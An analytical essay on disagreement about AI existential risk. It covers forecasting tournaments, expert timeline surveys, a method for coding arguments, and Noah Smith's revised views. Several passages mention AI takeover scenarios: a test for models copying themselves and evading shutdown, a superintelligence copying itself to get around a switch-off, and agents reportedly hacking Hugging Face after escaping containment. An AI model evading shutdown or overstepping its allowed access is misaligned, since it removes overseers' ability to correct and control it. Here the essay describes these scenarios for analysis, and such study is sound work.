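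| Most people who have studied a proposed solution to alignment agree that it should work in principle | 5%; 0.01% | 5%; 1.51% |
| AI reliably writes more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 70%; 0% | 65%; 0.48% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics | 20%; 0% | 10%; 0.29% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 10%; 0% | 25%; 0% |

The coding and mathematics rows are the clearest evidence that the skeptics were not relying on doubt about AI's abilities. The median skeptic thought AI would probably write long, reliable programs by 2030. The skeptics were also twice as optimistic as the concerned group that AI would solve the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or a Millennium Prize problem. Yet the median skeptic placed no value on learning the answer to either question. Anyone who tries to persuade such skeptics by showing them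 what AI can do in mathematics is arguing for something they already accept.

Each group's strongest crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants took such a change as a sign of convincing new evidence, rather than a reason to conform. Few skeptics extended the same trust to the alignment researchers. If at least three of the five named researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median skeptic's wouldn't change. Gus explained that if these researchers' reasoning didn't convince him now, he wasn't sure why a change in their opinion should.

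The test for copying and evading shutdown did the most to bring the groups together. If it found these abilities, the median skeptic would go to 1%, ten times the original figure. But the skeptics thought this very unlikely, so most of the expected agreement came from the concerned group, whose members would be somewhat reassured if 2030 arrived with no such result. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with one pair of participants:

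| | Chance of a positive result | Risk now | Risk if positive | Risk if negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (skeptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

They are 22.7 points apart now. A positive result would widen the gap to about 30 points, and a negative one would narrow it to about 19. Combining their forecasts gives a 22% chance of a positive result, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, only one point less than today. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at about 5% on their logarithmic scale. No other question about events by 2030 had a larger expected reduction for the typical pair.

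People could also draw opposite conclusions from the same result. If testers found these abilities, Ume would have lowered a 60% estimate to 3%, while several others in the concerned group would have raised theirs by 5 to 20 percentage points. Ume reasoned that a system clever enough to pass such a test and willing to reveal its abilities would probably be on our side, since a hostile one would hide them or already have used them.

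The two groups were just as divided over whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, and the two groups' forecasts didn't overlap. The skeptics expected powerful AI this century but evidently didn't expect it to transform the economy by 2070, and Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't either. Ten participants thought such growth would be a sign of greater danger, eight thought it would be a sign of less danger, and four saw no connection. Some of this disagreement comes from the question's wording, which excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. A participant called Stella therefore took rapid growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI. She would have put the risk at 1% with such growth and about 20% without it.

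These forecasts are also fragile. The concerned group twice estimated the risk if AI were to cause two increasingly deadly disasters by 2030. Its median was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% after about an hour. Participants also hadn't expected new AI policies to change their views much, yet some in the concerned group lowered their forecasts that spring because of the attention policymakers were giving AI. Rosenberg and colleagues simulated different samples of people to see how the rankings might vary, and most of the skeptics' ranking looked like noise. But the question about the superforecasters' own change of mind still ranked above each of the other questions in about three-quarters of the simulated samples.

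### The next thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer for a longer period and a broader set of bad outcomes. These included extinction (through accident, misuse or an AI's own intentions), the loss of half the population, and a fall in human well-being below 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one of these outcomes would happen because of AI within a thousand years, and the median skeptic gave 30%.

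| When the first bad outcome happens | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

(The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

The skeptics therefore expected most of the danger to come later, which would fit a belief that AI will take centuries to become dominant. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) makes this its main point, saying that even some skeptics see a real chance of a catastrophe over a thousand years. But the skeptics' 30% can't be compared directly with their 0.12%, because it covers a longer list of outcomes, including a surveillance state that makes people miserable. The skeptics thought that outcome more likely this century than the concerned group did (4% against 2%). Nobody gave a thousand-year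 forecast for extinction alone, so we can't tell whether the two groups would have agreed about it.

Even for this century, forecasts depend heavily on which outcome is being forecast. Asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median skeptic gave 1% and the median concerned participant 32%. A skeptic can be nearly certain that some people would survive and still fear an enormous disaster. Some did not accept the label "skeptic" for this reason. One wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance of such a disaster as they would to a 25% chance.

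### Disagreement about what needs proof

Rosenberg and colleagues think part of the gap comes from differences in the forecasters' general views of the world. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that humans, after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within decades, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would stay safe alongside something more intelligent, given how many large animals died out after humans arrived.

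The same difference affected how they built their forecasts. The skeptics tended to list the things that would have to go wrong and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned group tended to list what would have to go right. Carlsmith and Soares had the same dispute. One skeptic worked through a series of questions taken from Carlsmith and got a result about a hundredth of their existing estimate, but lowered that estimate only from 0.2% to 0.1% because they disliked giving numbers near zero. If multiplying a long chain of probabilities does bias estimates downward, as Soares argued, some of the skeptics' numbers may be too low, although this skeptic evidently didn't rely on the chain alone.

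Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about whether these were differences in worldview. One pointed out that we would need to know whether the concerned group also trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory, while someone who expects more of the same can point to history. This is a good explanation of why the two sides argue differently, but it doesn't make the theory more likely to be right.

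The first commenter also thought that supporters of an argument should worry if it fails to persuade careful people who have studied it for weeks. A concerned participant objected that the organizers had chosen these skeptics for their low forecasts. That makes the 2023 result weak evidence about superforecasters in general, but the tournament had not chosen its superforecasters this way, and they had hardly changed their forecasts either. It is unclear how much trust superforecasters deserve on this subject, since their records come mostly from geopolitical questions that last for months. The same participant also said that several members of the concerned group had records at least as good.

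### What counted as a catastrophe

Another commenter, who broadly agreed with the concerned group, estimated that the study's definition would cover only about a quarter of the existential risk they expected from an AI takeover. In one of their scenarios, AIs seize power and kill hundreds of millions of people but leave many others alive with a tiny share of a fast-growing economy. Humanity would permanently lose control of its future, but neither population nor economic output would fall far enough to meet the definition.

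If this commenter is right, the definition could change who counts as a skeptic. A person who put the chance of such a takeover at 3% would report a risk of about 0.75%, which looks like skepticism. The institute replied that its concerned advisers thought the definition covered enough of the danger, and that the gap remained very large when the question was about the death of 60% of humanity. This only partly answers the objection, because a takeover might not kill that many people either.

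The question about displacement has the opposite fault, since it includes outcomes that people might welcome. Humans could hand decisions to AI advisers that serve them well, or gradually merge with machines. Some participants said they didn't necessarily consider displacement bad. The difference between 2045 and 2450 therefore measures disagreement about how soon AI will become dominant, and a person could give an early date without fearing what follows.

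### Whether they still differ on timing

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the peer-reviewed version of the collaboration and appeared in the December 2025 issue of *Risk Analysis*. The forecasts date from the spring of 2023, so a writer who cites them as opinion in 2025 is citing views more than two years old.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel provides newer evidence on timing. It surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly over three years. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human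 labor.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Median year, if that happens | 2050 | 2047 |
| Even odds that AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 |

In 2022, superforecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than the experts did, but on these measures they now give slightly earlier dates. The gap between the two groups' ratings of AI's likely effect on society by 2040 also roughly halved in nine months. On a scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture scores 9, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

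The dates are easy to misquote because they assume that AGI arrives this century. On that assumption, the experts' median is 2050 and their 75% point is 2065. An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 reaches a 50% chance overall at the 62.5% point, in about 2057, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. The new definition of AGI is also stricter about both performance and cost, so the gap between the experts' 80% and the skeptics' 90% from 2023 doesn't show that forecasters have lost confidence.

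If superforecasters still think extinction is much less likely than experts do, the reason can't be that they expect AGI later. The published results don't include a new forecast of extinction, so nobody can split the gap again with 2026 figures. They do show that 70% of superforecasters expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 58% of experts. The definition of AGI leaves out physical work, which some of the 2023 skeptics thought AI would have to master before it could threaten anyone.

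## Counting conflation in public argument

Participants in these forecasting projects had to answer separate questions about whether powerful AI would arrive and what it would do. Nobody has to do that in a debate, an interview or a newspaper column, so people can easily confuse the three doubts. Byrnes called the mistake "rampant" in 2023, but he gave examples, which can't show how common it is. Counting it requires a rule that would lead two readers to the same answer about the same passage.

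### A coding rule

A passage conflates if it uses a premise about current methods to support a conclusion about advanced AI in general, and neither states nor clearly implies a linking premise. A coder can apply this in four steps:

1. Find the conclusion and check that it is about advanced AI in general, not just today's systems.
2. Check that at least one premise is about current methods.
3. Check that the speaker offers this premise as a reason for the conclusion and doesn't merely mention both.
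4. Look for a linking premise in the passage and in the speaker's nearby remarks.

If a passage fails any of the first three checks, the rule doesn't apply to it. The passages in this table are invented.

| Passage | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "LLMs can't plan, so AI will never threaten humanity." | Conflation | Ignores other methods |
| "LLMs can't plan, and a machine that can is a century away, so we can ignore the threat for now." | Linked | States a long delay |
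| "LLMs can't plan, so today's chatbots won't take over." | Rule doesn't apply | The conclusion is about current systems |
| "LLMs now pass law exams, so AI will destroy us." | Conflation | Doesn't say why exam results lead to advanced AI or why it would be dangerous |

The rule leaves out some mistakes. Someone who argues that advanced AI would be harmless because nobody can build it confuses feasibility with danger, but the coder wouldn't count the argument because its premise isn't about current methods.

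The words "clearly implied" will cause the most trouble. A reader can make any argument valid by adding a premise, so a coder who accepts every such premise as implied will never find a conflation. A better test is whether the speaker's other words commit them to that premise. For example, a speaker who says "not in my grandchildren's lifetime" is committed to a long delay, but one who never mentions other methods has taken no position on them.

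Coders also need to know what the speaker was replying to. If an opponent says that LLMs will become superintelligent by 2030 and kill everyone, "LLMs will stall" is a good answer. The speaker conflates the two doubts only if they go on to conclude that advanced AI is no threat.

### Mitchell and LeCun at the Munk Debate

On June 22, 2023, four researchers in Toronto debated the resolution that "AI research and development poses an existential threat." Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) lists Bengio and Max Tegmark of MIT for the resolution, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute against it. The resolution doesn't mention LLMs or set a date.

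Bengio and Tegmark thought superhuman AI might be five to twenty years away, partly because of what LLMs could already do. Mitchell rejected this kind of inference. *Munk Debate on AI*, a post about the event, quotes her as saying that people can acknowledge the advances "without extrapolating to unfounded speculations of emerging superintelligent AI".

Her sentence passes the first three checks. She was arguing against the resolution, so her conclusion covered AI research of every kind. Her premise, that recent advances are no reason to expect superintelligence, was about current methods, and she offered it in support of her side. The quoted sentence contains no linking premise. But the post describes her central view as the claim that superhuman AGI is too far off to be worth taking seriously now, and this claim about delay supplies the link. A coder who saw only the quotation would miss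 it and record a conflation.

However, the link is too weak to defeat the resolution. If superintelligence were a century away, there might be little reason to act now, but the research leading to it could still threaten humanity's existence. Her argument is therefore weak, but it is not a conflation. Her opponents could have asked how sure she was of the delay and why a delay should settle a resolution that set no date.

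Mitchell also has a reason for optimism that doesn't depend on timing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes an April 2024 interview with *El País* in which she said of a superintelligent system, "I don't believe that it wouldn't care about our values". She doubts the danger as well as the methods, so recording her sentence from the debate as a conflation would tell a coder very little about her beliefs.

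LeCun argued for the same side on different grounds. He seems to have expected human-level AI about as soon as Bengio and Tegmark did, though not from LLMs, and to have thought that engineers could make it safe. His criticism of LLMs was therefore not his reason for rejecting the resolution, though a listener who remembered only that both opponents had dismissed LLMs could easily think it was. *Munk Debate on AI* states a preference for a second speaker who argued that AGI is easy to make safe, and such a pair would have made the subject of the disagreement much clearer.

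For the fourth step, a coder could also use the pre-debate interviews with all four speakers, which the host, Rudyard Griffiths, recorded and The Hub published. If a speaker states a linking premise in the interview but not in the debate, they probably left it out for lack of time.

### When critics of LLMs count as objectors

People who worry about AI make the corresponding mistake when they treat a critic of LLMs as someone who denies the risk. Field's survey is a mild case. It puts its nine statements under the heading "AI Safety Objections and Beliefs", and one of them is "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI", so anyone who disagrees with that statement appears to be objecting to AI safety. The categories come from Yampolskiy's catalogue, which Field's bibliography lists under the title *AI Risk Denialism*.

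To apply the rule here, the coder has to treat the premise and conclusion as claims about a person. The premise is that a respondent doubts existing paradigms, and the conclusion is that the respondent objects to AI safety. Field doesn't state a premise linking the two, such as that doubters usually also expect a long delay. One could be implied for Gates's interviewees, because they had raised the point in reply to an argument about risk, but a survey respondent who ticks "disagree" hasn't replied to any argument. Byrnes, who does research on AI safety, could tick that box and would then seem to object to AI safety.

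The heading therefore conflates doubt about current AI methods with doubt about AI risk when it is applied to the survey's respondents. This does little harm, because Field's analysis never calls these people skeptics based on that one answer alone. Yampolskiy's title is worse, because it labels everyone who raises such an objection a denier.

### How the podcast study took arguments apart

A much larger set of arguments comes from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a series of two- to three-hour interviews with scientists, executives and other guests. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026, revised September 2026) analysed what guests said about the risks and effects of AI in episodes 1 to 493, released between April 2018 and March 2026.

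The language models DeepSeek and Claude analyzed the conversations separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their results with the source text and made the final decision. The models first summarized each guest's remarks about AI, leaving out Fridman's, then divided each summary into conclusions and the chains of premises behind them. They classified each premise as a present or past fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a value judgement or a definition, and marked whether the guest had stated it or left it implicit.

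This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk. A typical chain had four to seven premises. The models classified 209 of the conclusions under existential risk, and labeled 87 of those optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral.

To check the extraction, two doctoral students worked through thirty of the summaries themselves and then reviewed what the models had found. In November 2025, one or both students had reservations about 11 of 109 chains. They repeated this with an improved version in June 2026 and accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation. Neither found any invented content. This is good evidence that the models can extract the reasoning from a summary, but the students compared the chains with the summaries, not with the original conversations. They also used the same thirty summaries both times, so the improved version might do somewhat worse on new ones.

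Koçak and colleagues then had the models compare every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, 9,182 pairs in all. The models labeled the two conclusions incompatible in 82% of the pairs. For those pairs, they looked for premises that contradicted each other. They called a disagreement a root if settling the others would not remove it.

| What the speakers disagreed about | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
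|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions | 4.0% | 5.5% |

The last column shows the shares we should expect if speakers were equally likely to disagree about any premise. Forecasts account for more than twice their expected share of the disagreement, and facts account for only half of theirs. Each conclusion appears in dozens of pairs, so the thousands of pairs provide much less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly resampling the conclusions, and the results for forecasts, facts and causes held up.

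They conclude that people on the two sides disagree mostly about how AI will develop and what it will do, and much less about what would be desirable. But these categories don't match the three doubts. "LLMs will stall" and "superintelligence will leave us alone" are both forecasts, so the 25.7% could be about methods, danger or a mixture.

Individual comparisons are more informative. For LeCun and Yampolskiy, the models found seven disagreements with three roots. The two men disagree about whether superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AIs could stop rogue ones, and whether people's past success in finding countermeasures is any guide to a danger that allows no second chance. The models did not find a disagreement in their arguments about whether LLMs will stall.

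### Optimistic arguments that start from current methods

The study also catalogues the arguments on each side by the mechanism they rely on. For existential risk, it lists 38 optimistic mechanisms and the number of chains that use each one. The counts add up to 101. This table sorts the mechanisms into broader groups, mostly following the study's own headings.

| What the optimistic argument relies on | Chains listed |
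|---|---|
| No near-term path to superintelligence (10), or a distant timeline (2) | 12 |
| AI would lack dangerous motives, or people could control it | 29 |
| AI would protect humanity or be a good successor | 20 |
| Other threats matter more, or the fear of AI is unfounded | 17 |
| The danger is human misuse or social harm | 12 |
| Other technical or physical obstacles to an AI catastrophe | 11 |

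The 29 chains in the second row express doubt about danger. Six rely on the claim that AI has no drive to survive or dominate because engineers designed it and it did not evolve. Four rely on the claim that a truly intelligent machine would not pursue a single destructive goal, and another four on the claim that people could supervise AI or switch it off. Arguments of this kind are more than twice as common as arguments that rely on the limits of current methods.

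Dividing 12 by 87 (14%) does not give the share of optimistic conclusions that conflate, partly because the 12 are listings and the 87 are conclusions. There are 101 listings for the 87 conclusions, so some chains must appear under several mechanisms or some conclusions must have more than one chain. The 12 listings might therefore come from fewer than 12 conclusions.

A premise about timing may also be a legitimate link. In the two chains about a distant timeline, the speakers argue that if the danger is centuries away, people today can do little about it, later generations will be better placed to act, and there are urgent problems to deal with in the meantime. They conclude only that existential risk should not dominate today's priorities. The coding rule does not count either argument as conflation, even if the speakers are wrong about the timeline.

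The other ten are harder to code. According to the catalogue, these speakers say that progress has been narrow and gradual, and that general intelligence may need breakthroughs beyond deep learning. They conclude that an AI catastrophe is "not imminent or credible". If the breakthroughs take a long time, a catastrophe is not imminent, but calling it not credible requires a further claim, such as that the breakthroughs will never come or that what they produce will be harmless. The catalogue gives one summary for all ten speakers, so we can't tell which of them drew the stronger conclusion.

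The count of 12 may also be too low, because some arguments in the other groups start from current AI. In eight chains, speakers say that AI systems are tools without a will of their own and conclude that the danger comes from human misuse. That may be true of today's systems, but someone who extends it to superintelligence needs to explain why it would still hold. Three more chains rely on the claim that actual AI techniques don't produce sudden self-improvement, one on the fragility of present and near-future systems, and one on how little LLMs help with making bioweapons.

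In the last of these, LeCun argues that an LLM gives hardly any more help with bioweapons than a search engine or a library, and uses this to support the view that fears of AI-made bioweapons in general are exaggerated. A more capable system might help a great deal, so this step by itself would count as a conflation. He also argues that even governments avoid such weapons because they can't protect their own people from them. That argument doesn't depend on what AI can do. Anyone counting conflations would have to specify whether one bad step is enough or whether the conclusion as a whole has to depend on it.

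Adding these 13 chains to the 12 gives 25 out of 101 that a coder would want to examine. On this evidence, between an eighth and a quarter of the optimistic arguments start from current methods, and the share that conflates is probably smaller, since some speakers supply a linking premise. Byrnes could still be right that the mistake is rampant, because he was talking about public discourse in general. Someone writing a headline or a short post usually doesn't have room for the linking premise that a guest could state in three hours of talking.

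The pessimistic side of the catalogue looks similar. It has 32 mechanisms with 115 listings, of which 13 start from the progress or failures of current AI. In nine of these, speakers argue that scaling and new breakthroughs are advancing capabilities quickly while safety work lags behind, so superhuman AI could arrive before anyone is ready. This links today's progress to advanced AI but doesn't explain why being unprepared would be fatal. In the other four, speakers say that current systems already fail and that the damage a failure can do grows with a system's capability. The second claim explicitly links current failures to future risk, so these four don't conflate the two, though people who expect better systems to be more reliable will dispute that claim.

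### Why the study can't measure conflation

Koçak and colleagues did not set out to count conflation, and two features of their method would hide it. The models treated each speaker's reasoning as coherent and filled in premises the speaker had left out. The researchers found at least one such premise behind 76% of conclusions. This method is a sensible way to understand what people mean, but it might credit a speaker who never thought about other methods with a linking premise the models wrote.

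The models may not often fill in unstated claims about timing. Speakers had stated about 95% of the forecasts that the models recorded, compared with about two-thirds of the causal claims. Either people usually state their forecasts or the models seldom add unstated ones. If the models seldom add them, their output would still show when an argument lacks a claim about delay.

The other problem is how the models classified conclusions by topic. In one of the study's examples, the robotics researcher Sergey Levine said that current AI risks have more to do with unreliable systems and human misuse than with systems being too capable. The models classified this as optimistic about existential risk, although Levine was talking about current risks. At least one of the 87 optimistic conclusions may therefore not be about advanced AI, and a coder would exclude it at the first step.

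Other relevant remarks may be missing from the 87. The models put 427 conclusions under the pace of AI development, twice as many as under existential risk, though a conclusion could have up to three topics. If a guest said that LLMs were about to stall and left listeners to infer that this was reassuring, the remark might appear only under pace.

### Short answers and popular arguments

Short written answers leave more room for conflation than long interviews do. Three of the ten answers that Field published about the top misconception argue from current methods. One says that the current approach won't lead to general AI, which a strict coder would count as a conflation because it gives no link. Another rules out all neural techniques but draws no clear conclusion about advanced AI. The third says that LLMs have no motives of their own, but it begins with the general claim that intelligence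 and autonomy are independent. That claim is a link because it also applies to machines more intelligent than LLMs.

Even these codes are uncertain. Another respondent wrote only that AIs can be turned off if they behave badly, which could be their own view or an example of the misconception. The answer about the current approach is ambiguous in the same way, although its exclamation mark suggests that the respondent was correcting other people. Field selected the ten answers for publication, so finding one probable conflation among them doesn't show how common conflation is.

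Field also published four criticisms of the passages that respondents had read. Two of them are objections to extrapolating trends. One respondent compares it to assuming that a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons will be as intelligent as a person. The other points out that if transistors kept shrinking at their past rate, they would eventually be smaller than physics allows. Both doubt a forecast based on current trends, but this isn't conflation, because they were responding to a question about a passage and neither goes on to say that advanced AI would be safe.

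Swoboda and colleagues took a different approach and reconstructed the three arguments against worrying about existential risk that they considered most popular in the media. None of the three includes a premise that current methods will stall:

- **Distraction.** Talk of existential risk increases hype, gives technology executives influence over policy and turns attention to the future, so it distracts people from the harm AI does now.
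- **Human frailty.** AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human carelessness, error or malice. We already have good reasons to guard against those, so there is little need to study superintelligence.
- **Checkpoints.** Before a superintelligence could destroy us, people would have several chances to stop it. They could refuse to build it, keep it away from weapons or switch it off.

The conclusion of the distraction argument is about attention, so it could be true even if advanced AI were certain to kill everyone. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for it. They point out that California's governor signed laws on deepfakes but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, and that ChatGPT is a better explanation for the surge in investment than talk of extinction.

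They object that the argument from human frailty becomes trivial if every bad decision counts as frailty, and that people may have to study superintelligence to learn which errors matter. This is persuasive because a general campaign against carelessness would not tell engineers which mistakes to avoid.

The checkpoints argument accepts that superintelligence may be possible, so it expresses doubt about danger and not about methods. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a short version of it, advising people who fear a doomsday computer, "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could get around any checkpoint that comes after it exists, for example by copying itself before anyone tried to switch it off. Stopping earlier would require companies to recognize the danger and cooperate, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute called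 for in 2023. (One of the paper's authors works for that institute.)

One version of the checkpoints argument does include a claim about timing. Blake Richards and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a machine would need a fully automated economy before it could do without people, and that such an economy is a long way off. They argued that this would give humanity many opportunities to change course. Their argument does link present limits to future safety, though a reader may doubt that humanity would use those opportunities.

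If these are the three most popular arguments, conflation of the kind defined here is not the main way people dismiss AI risk in the press. But Swoboda and colleagues chose them by judgement, without counting articles. They also cared more about presenting each argument clearly than about reporting exactly what any critic had said. Like the models in the podcast study, they may have filled gaps in the original arguments.

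They did find another kind of confusion. Writers often use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably, whether or not they worry about AI. This makes the first step of the coding rule harder, because a columnist who says that AI won't be catastrophic may be denying that it will kill everyone or that it will cause mass unemployment.

### How to measure the rate

It is unknown how often people conflate doubt about current AI methods with doubt about AI risk. The podcast study, the analysis by Swoboda and colleagues, the surveys by Field and Grace, and the interviews by Gates did not measure it. The podcast catalogue supports only the rough figures above for how many arguments start from current methods.

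The quickest way to find out would be to reuse the podcast material, since Koçak and colleagues have published their prompts, code and analysis data. A researcher could find every chain, on both sides, in which a premise about current methods supports a conclusion about advanced AI. Two coders would then read the original conversation and apply the four steps without relying on premises that the models had filled in. The researcher could report one rate that counts only links the speaker stated and another that also counts clearly implied ones. If the two rates were far apart, most of the apparent conflation would depend on interpretation.

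The coders' agreement needs careful measurement because conflation may be rare. If two coders each mark 10% of passages as conflating, they will agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If these coders agreed on 90% of passages, kappa would be only (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The rule would then need to be clearer before anyone trusted the count.

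The researcher would also have to choose a denominator. Ten conflations might be 10% of all optimistic arguments but 40% of those that start from current methods. The first figure measures how common the conflation is in optimistic public argument, and the second measures how often people make it when they argue from the limits of LLMs. To estimate a rate near 12% to within five percentage points, a researcher would need about 160 passages, preferably from 160 different speakers. Podcast guests are not typical of the public, so newspapers and social media would need separate samples.

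Even a careful count of passages would measure what people say, not what they believe. For example, Mitchell's sentence at the Munk Debate leaves out a step in her argument that she gave elsewhere. A survey could test beliefs more directly by asking people to assume that current methods will never produce advanced AI, and then estimate the total risk of existential catastrophe by 2100. Later in the survey, they would estimate the chance that another method succeeds by then (*q*) and the risk if it does (*r2*).

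Under that assumption, the total should be at least q × r2. Someone who puts the total at 1% but later gives q as 50% and r2 as 20% has contradicted themselves, because those answers imply at least 10%. They most likely heard "current methods will fail" and stopped thinking about the alternatives. The same questions can also reveal an inconsistency in a worried person's answers. If they keep the total at 20% but give q as 10% and r2 as 50%, those answers account for only 5%, so their total is too high unless they think lesser systems could cause the other 15%.

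## Checking whether risk views moved as AI advanced

Besides asking hypothetical questions, one can find out what a person's estimate of the risk rests on by checking whether it changed as AI improved. If someone thought the risk was low because they doubted current methods, their estimate should have risen as those methods succeeded. If they now accept that the methods work but still think the risk is low, their estimate must have rested on something else, most likely doubt about the danger.

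The formula for total risk shows how large a rise to expect. If B, the invented doubter of LLMs, were impressed enough by them to adopt A's values of p, B's estimate of total risk would rise from 11% to 17% for 2050 and from 1.4% to 10.2% for 2035. The test therefore works best on forecasts about the near future, before a successor to LLMs has had time to arrive. C, who expected LLMs to succeed from the start and thought them safe, would go only from 0.85% to just under 1% after becoming 95% sure of their success.

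Sometimes a single recent statement is enough to put an upper limit on r1, the risk if current methods produce advanced AI. The total risk is at least p × r1, where p is the chance that they do, so r1 can't be larger than the total divided by p. Someone who now puts p at 80% and the total risk at 0.5% must think r1 is at most about 0.6%. But checking whether someone's risk estimate rose doesn't work for people who still expect LLMs to stall, because their p hasn't risen and so they have no reason to raise the total.

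Someone who puts the risk from AI at 0.1%, as the skeptics of 2023 did, can't expect to end up at 10% without contradicting themselves. In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith advised people who make such a jump anyway to just say "oops" rather than defend their old view for the sake of consistency.

### Other reasons why estimates move

People can change their minds about AI risk for reasons other than better AI. In *The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti, 2026), a blogger describes going from general optimism about AI to extreme concern, with changes of mind about economics, alignment, control and stagnation. Because these beliefs changed together, we can't attribute the new concern to more capable models alone.

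Social pressure can raise or lower a person's stated estimate of AI risk. The economist Noah Smith says that officials in Washington first check that he isn't "with the Yudkowsky people". Anyone who wants those officials to listen has a reason to sound unlike Yudkowsky, whatever they privately think.

Incidents complicate the test because they can be evidence about danger as well as capability. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the incident showed both that agents were skilled at hacking and that a leading company had failed to contain them. A person who became more worried that month might have been reacting to either fact.

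Critics can also credit a success to something other than the method they doubted. Developers turned chatbots into agents largely by adding reinforcement learning to models trained on text. Someone who doubted only the text predictors of 2023 can therefore fairly say that agents didn't prove them wrong, though someone who had ruled out neural networks altogether can't give the same reply.

### How Noah Smith changed his mind

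Smith, who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, has recorded his views in unusual detail. *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (Smith, 2023) gave two reasons not to worry. The first was that LLMs were not AGI and might not even have brought it closer. The second was that a program that only talks could not plausibly cause any of the six ways he considered in which humanity might quickly die out, from nuclear war to environmental disaster. A chatbot might teach terrorists to make a weapon, but he thought they could find the same instructions with a search engine.

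He kept doubt about current AI methods separate from doubt about AI risk, because he allowed that AGI might exist one day and might kill everyone. A commenter complained that almost nobody in AI safety feared the LLMs of the time anyway.

In December 2025, Smith wrote in *My thoughts on AI safety* that he wasn't very afraid of superintelligence destroying humanity. On February 13, 2026, he wrote in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* that AI would overtake human intelligence within a couple of years, if it hadn't already. A few days later, in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith (2026) said he had become much more worried about a catastrophe that kills people. Soon afterwards, he told the podcast host Liron Shapira in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* that he put the chance of extinction or the collapse of civilization at about 10%.

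He says his mistake in 2023 was to treat LLMs as chatbots. He had missed that computer code is a language too, so a model that learns to write it can do far more than talk. He now fears that a terrorist will have an agent design a hundred deadly viruses and hack into laboratories to make them. This part of his risk estimate did depend on his doubts about what current methods could do, and he raised it when those methods succeeded.

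His estimate of the danger from superintelligence hardly changed. Smith expects that an AI able to control the physical world would see peaceful coexistence as a better bet than genocide, since smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. The comparison may not hold for a machine that doesn't share human motives. But his argument didn't depend on LLMs failing, so their success gave him no reason to drop it. Compared with the invented experts, he moved toward A on what LLMs can do and stayed close to C on whether a superintelligence would turn against people.

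Smith also worries for the opposite of the usual reason. He was surprised by how long agents keep working toward whatever goal a person sets, and he thinks an obedient and very powerful AI will come before one with a will of its own. He told Shapira that misbehaving agents reassure him, because they might disobey a murderous owner and they warn society of the danger. Someone who fears AI's own goals would take the same misbehavior as bad news. We need to know which catastrophe a person has in mind to predict how a new result will affect their estimate.

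The size of Smith's change is less certain than its direction. Shapira recalled that Smith had given extinction a 0.1% chance in December, but the new 10% also covers the collapse of civilization, which Smith says he might earlier have put at 1%. By that estimate, the rise is tenfold rather than a hundredfold. When Shapira asked what he would have said a year before about the scenarios behind the 10%, Smith first said it would probably have been about the same, then explained that he meant if he had known how agents would turn out.

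In his December essay, he also promised to explain "what actually scares me about AI" after dealing with superintelligence, so he already had another worry. Part of the rise may come from counting a risk he had previously left out.

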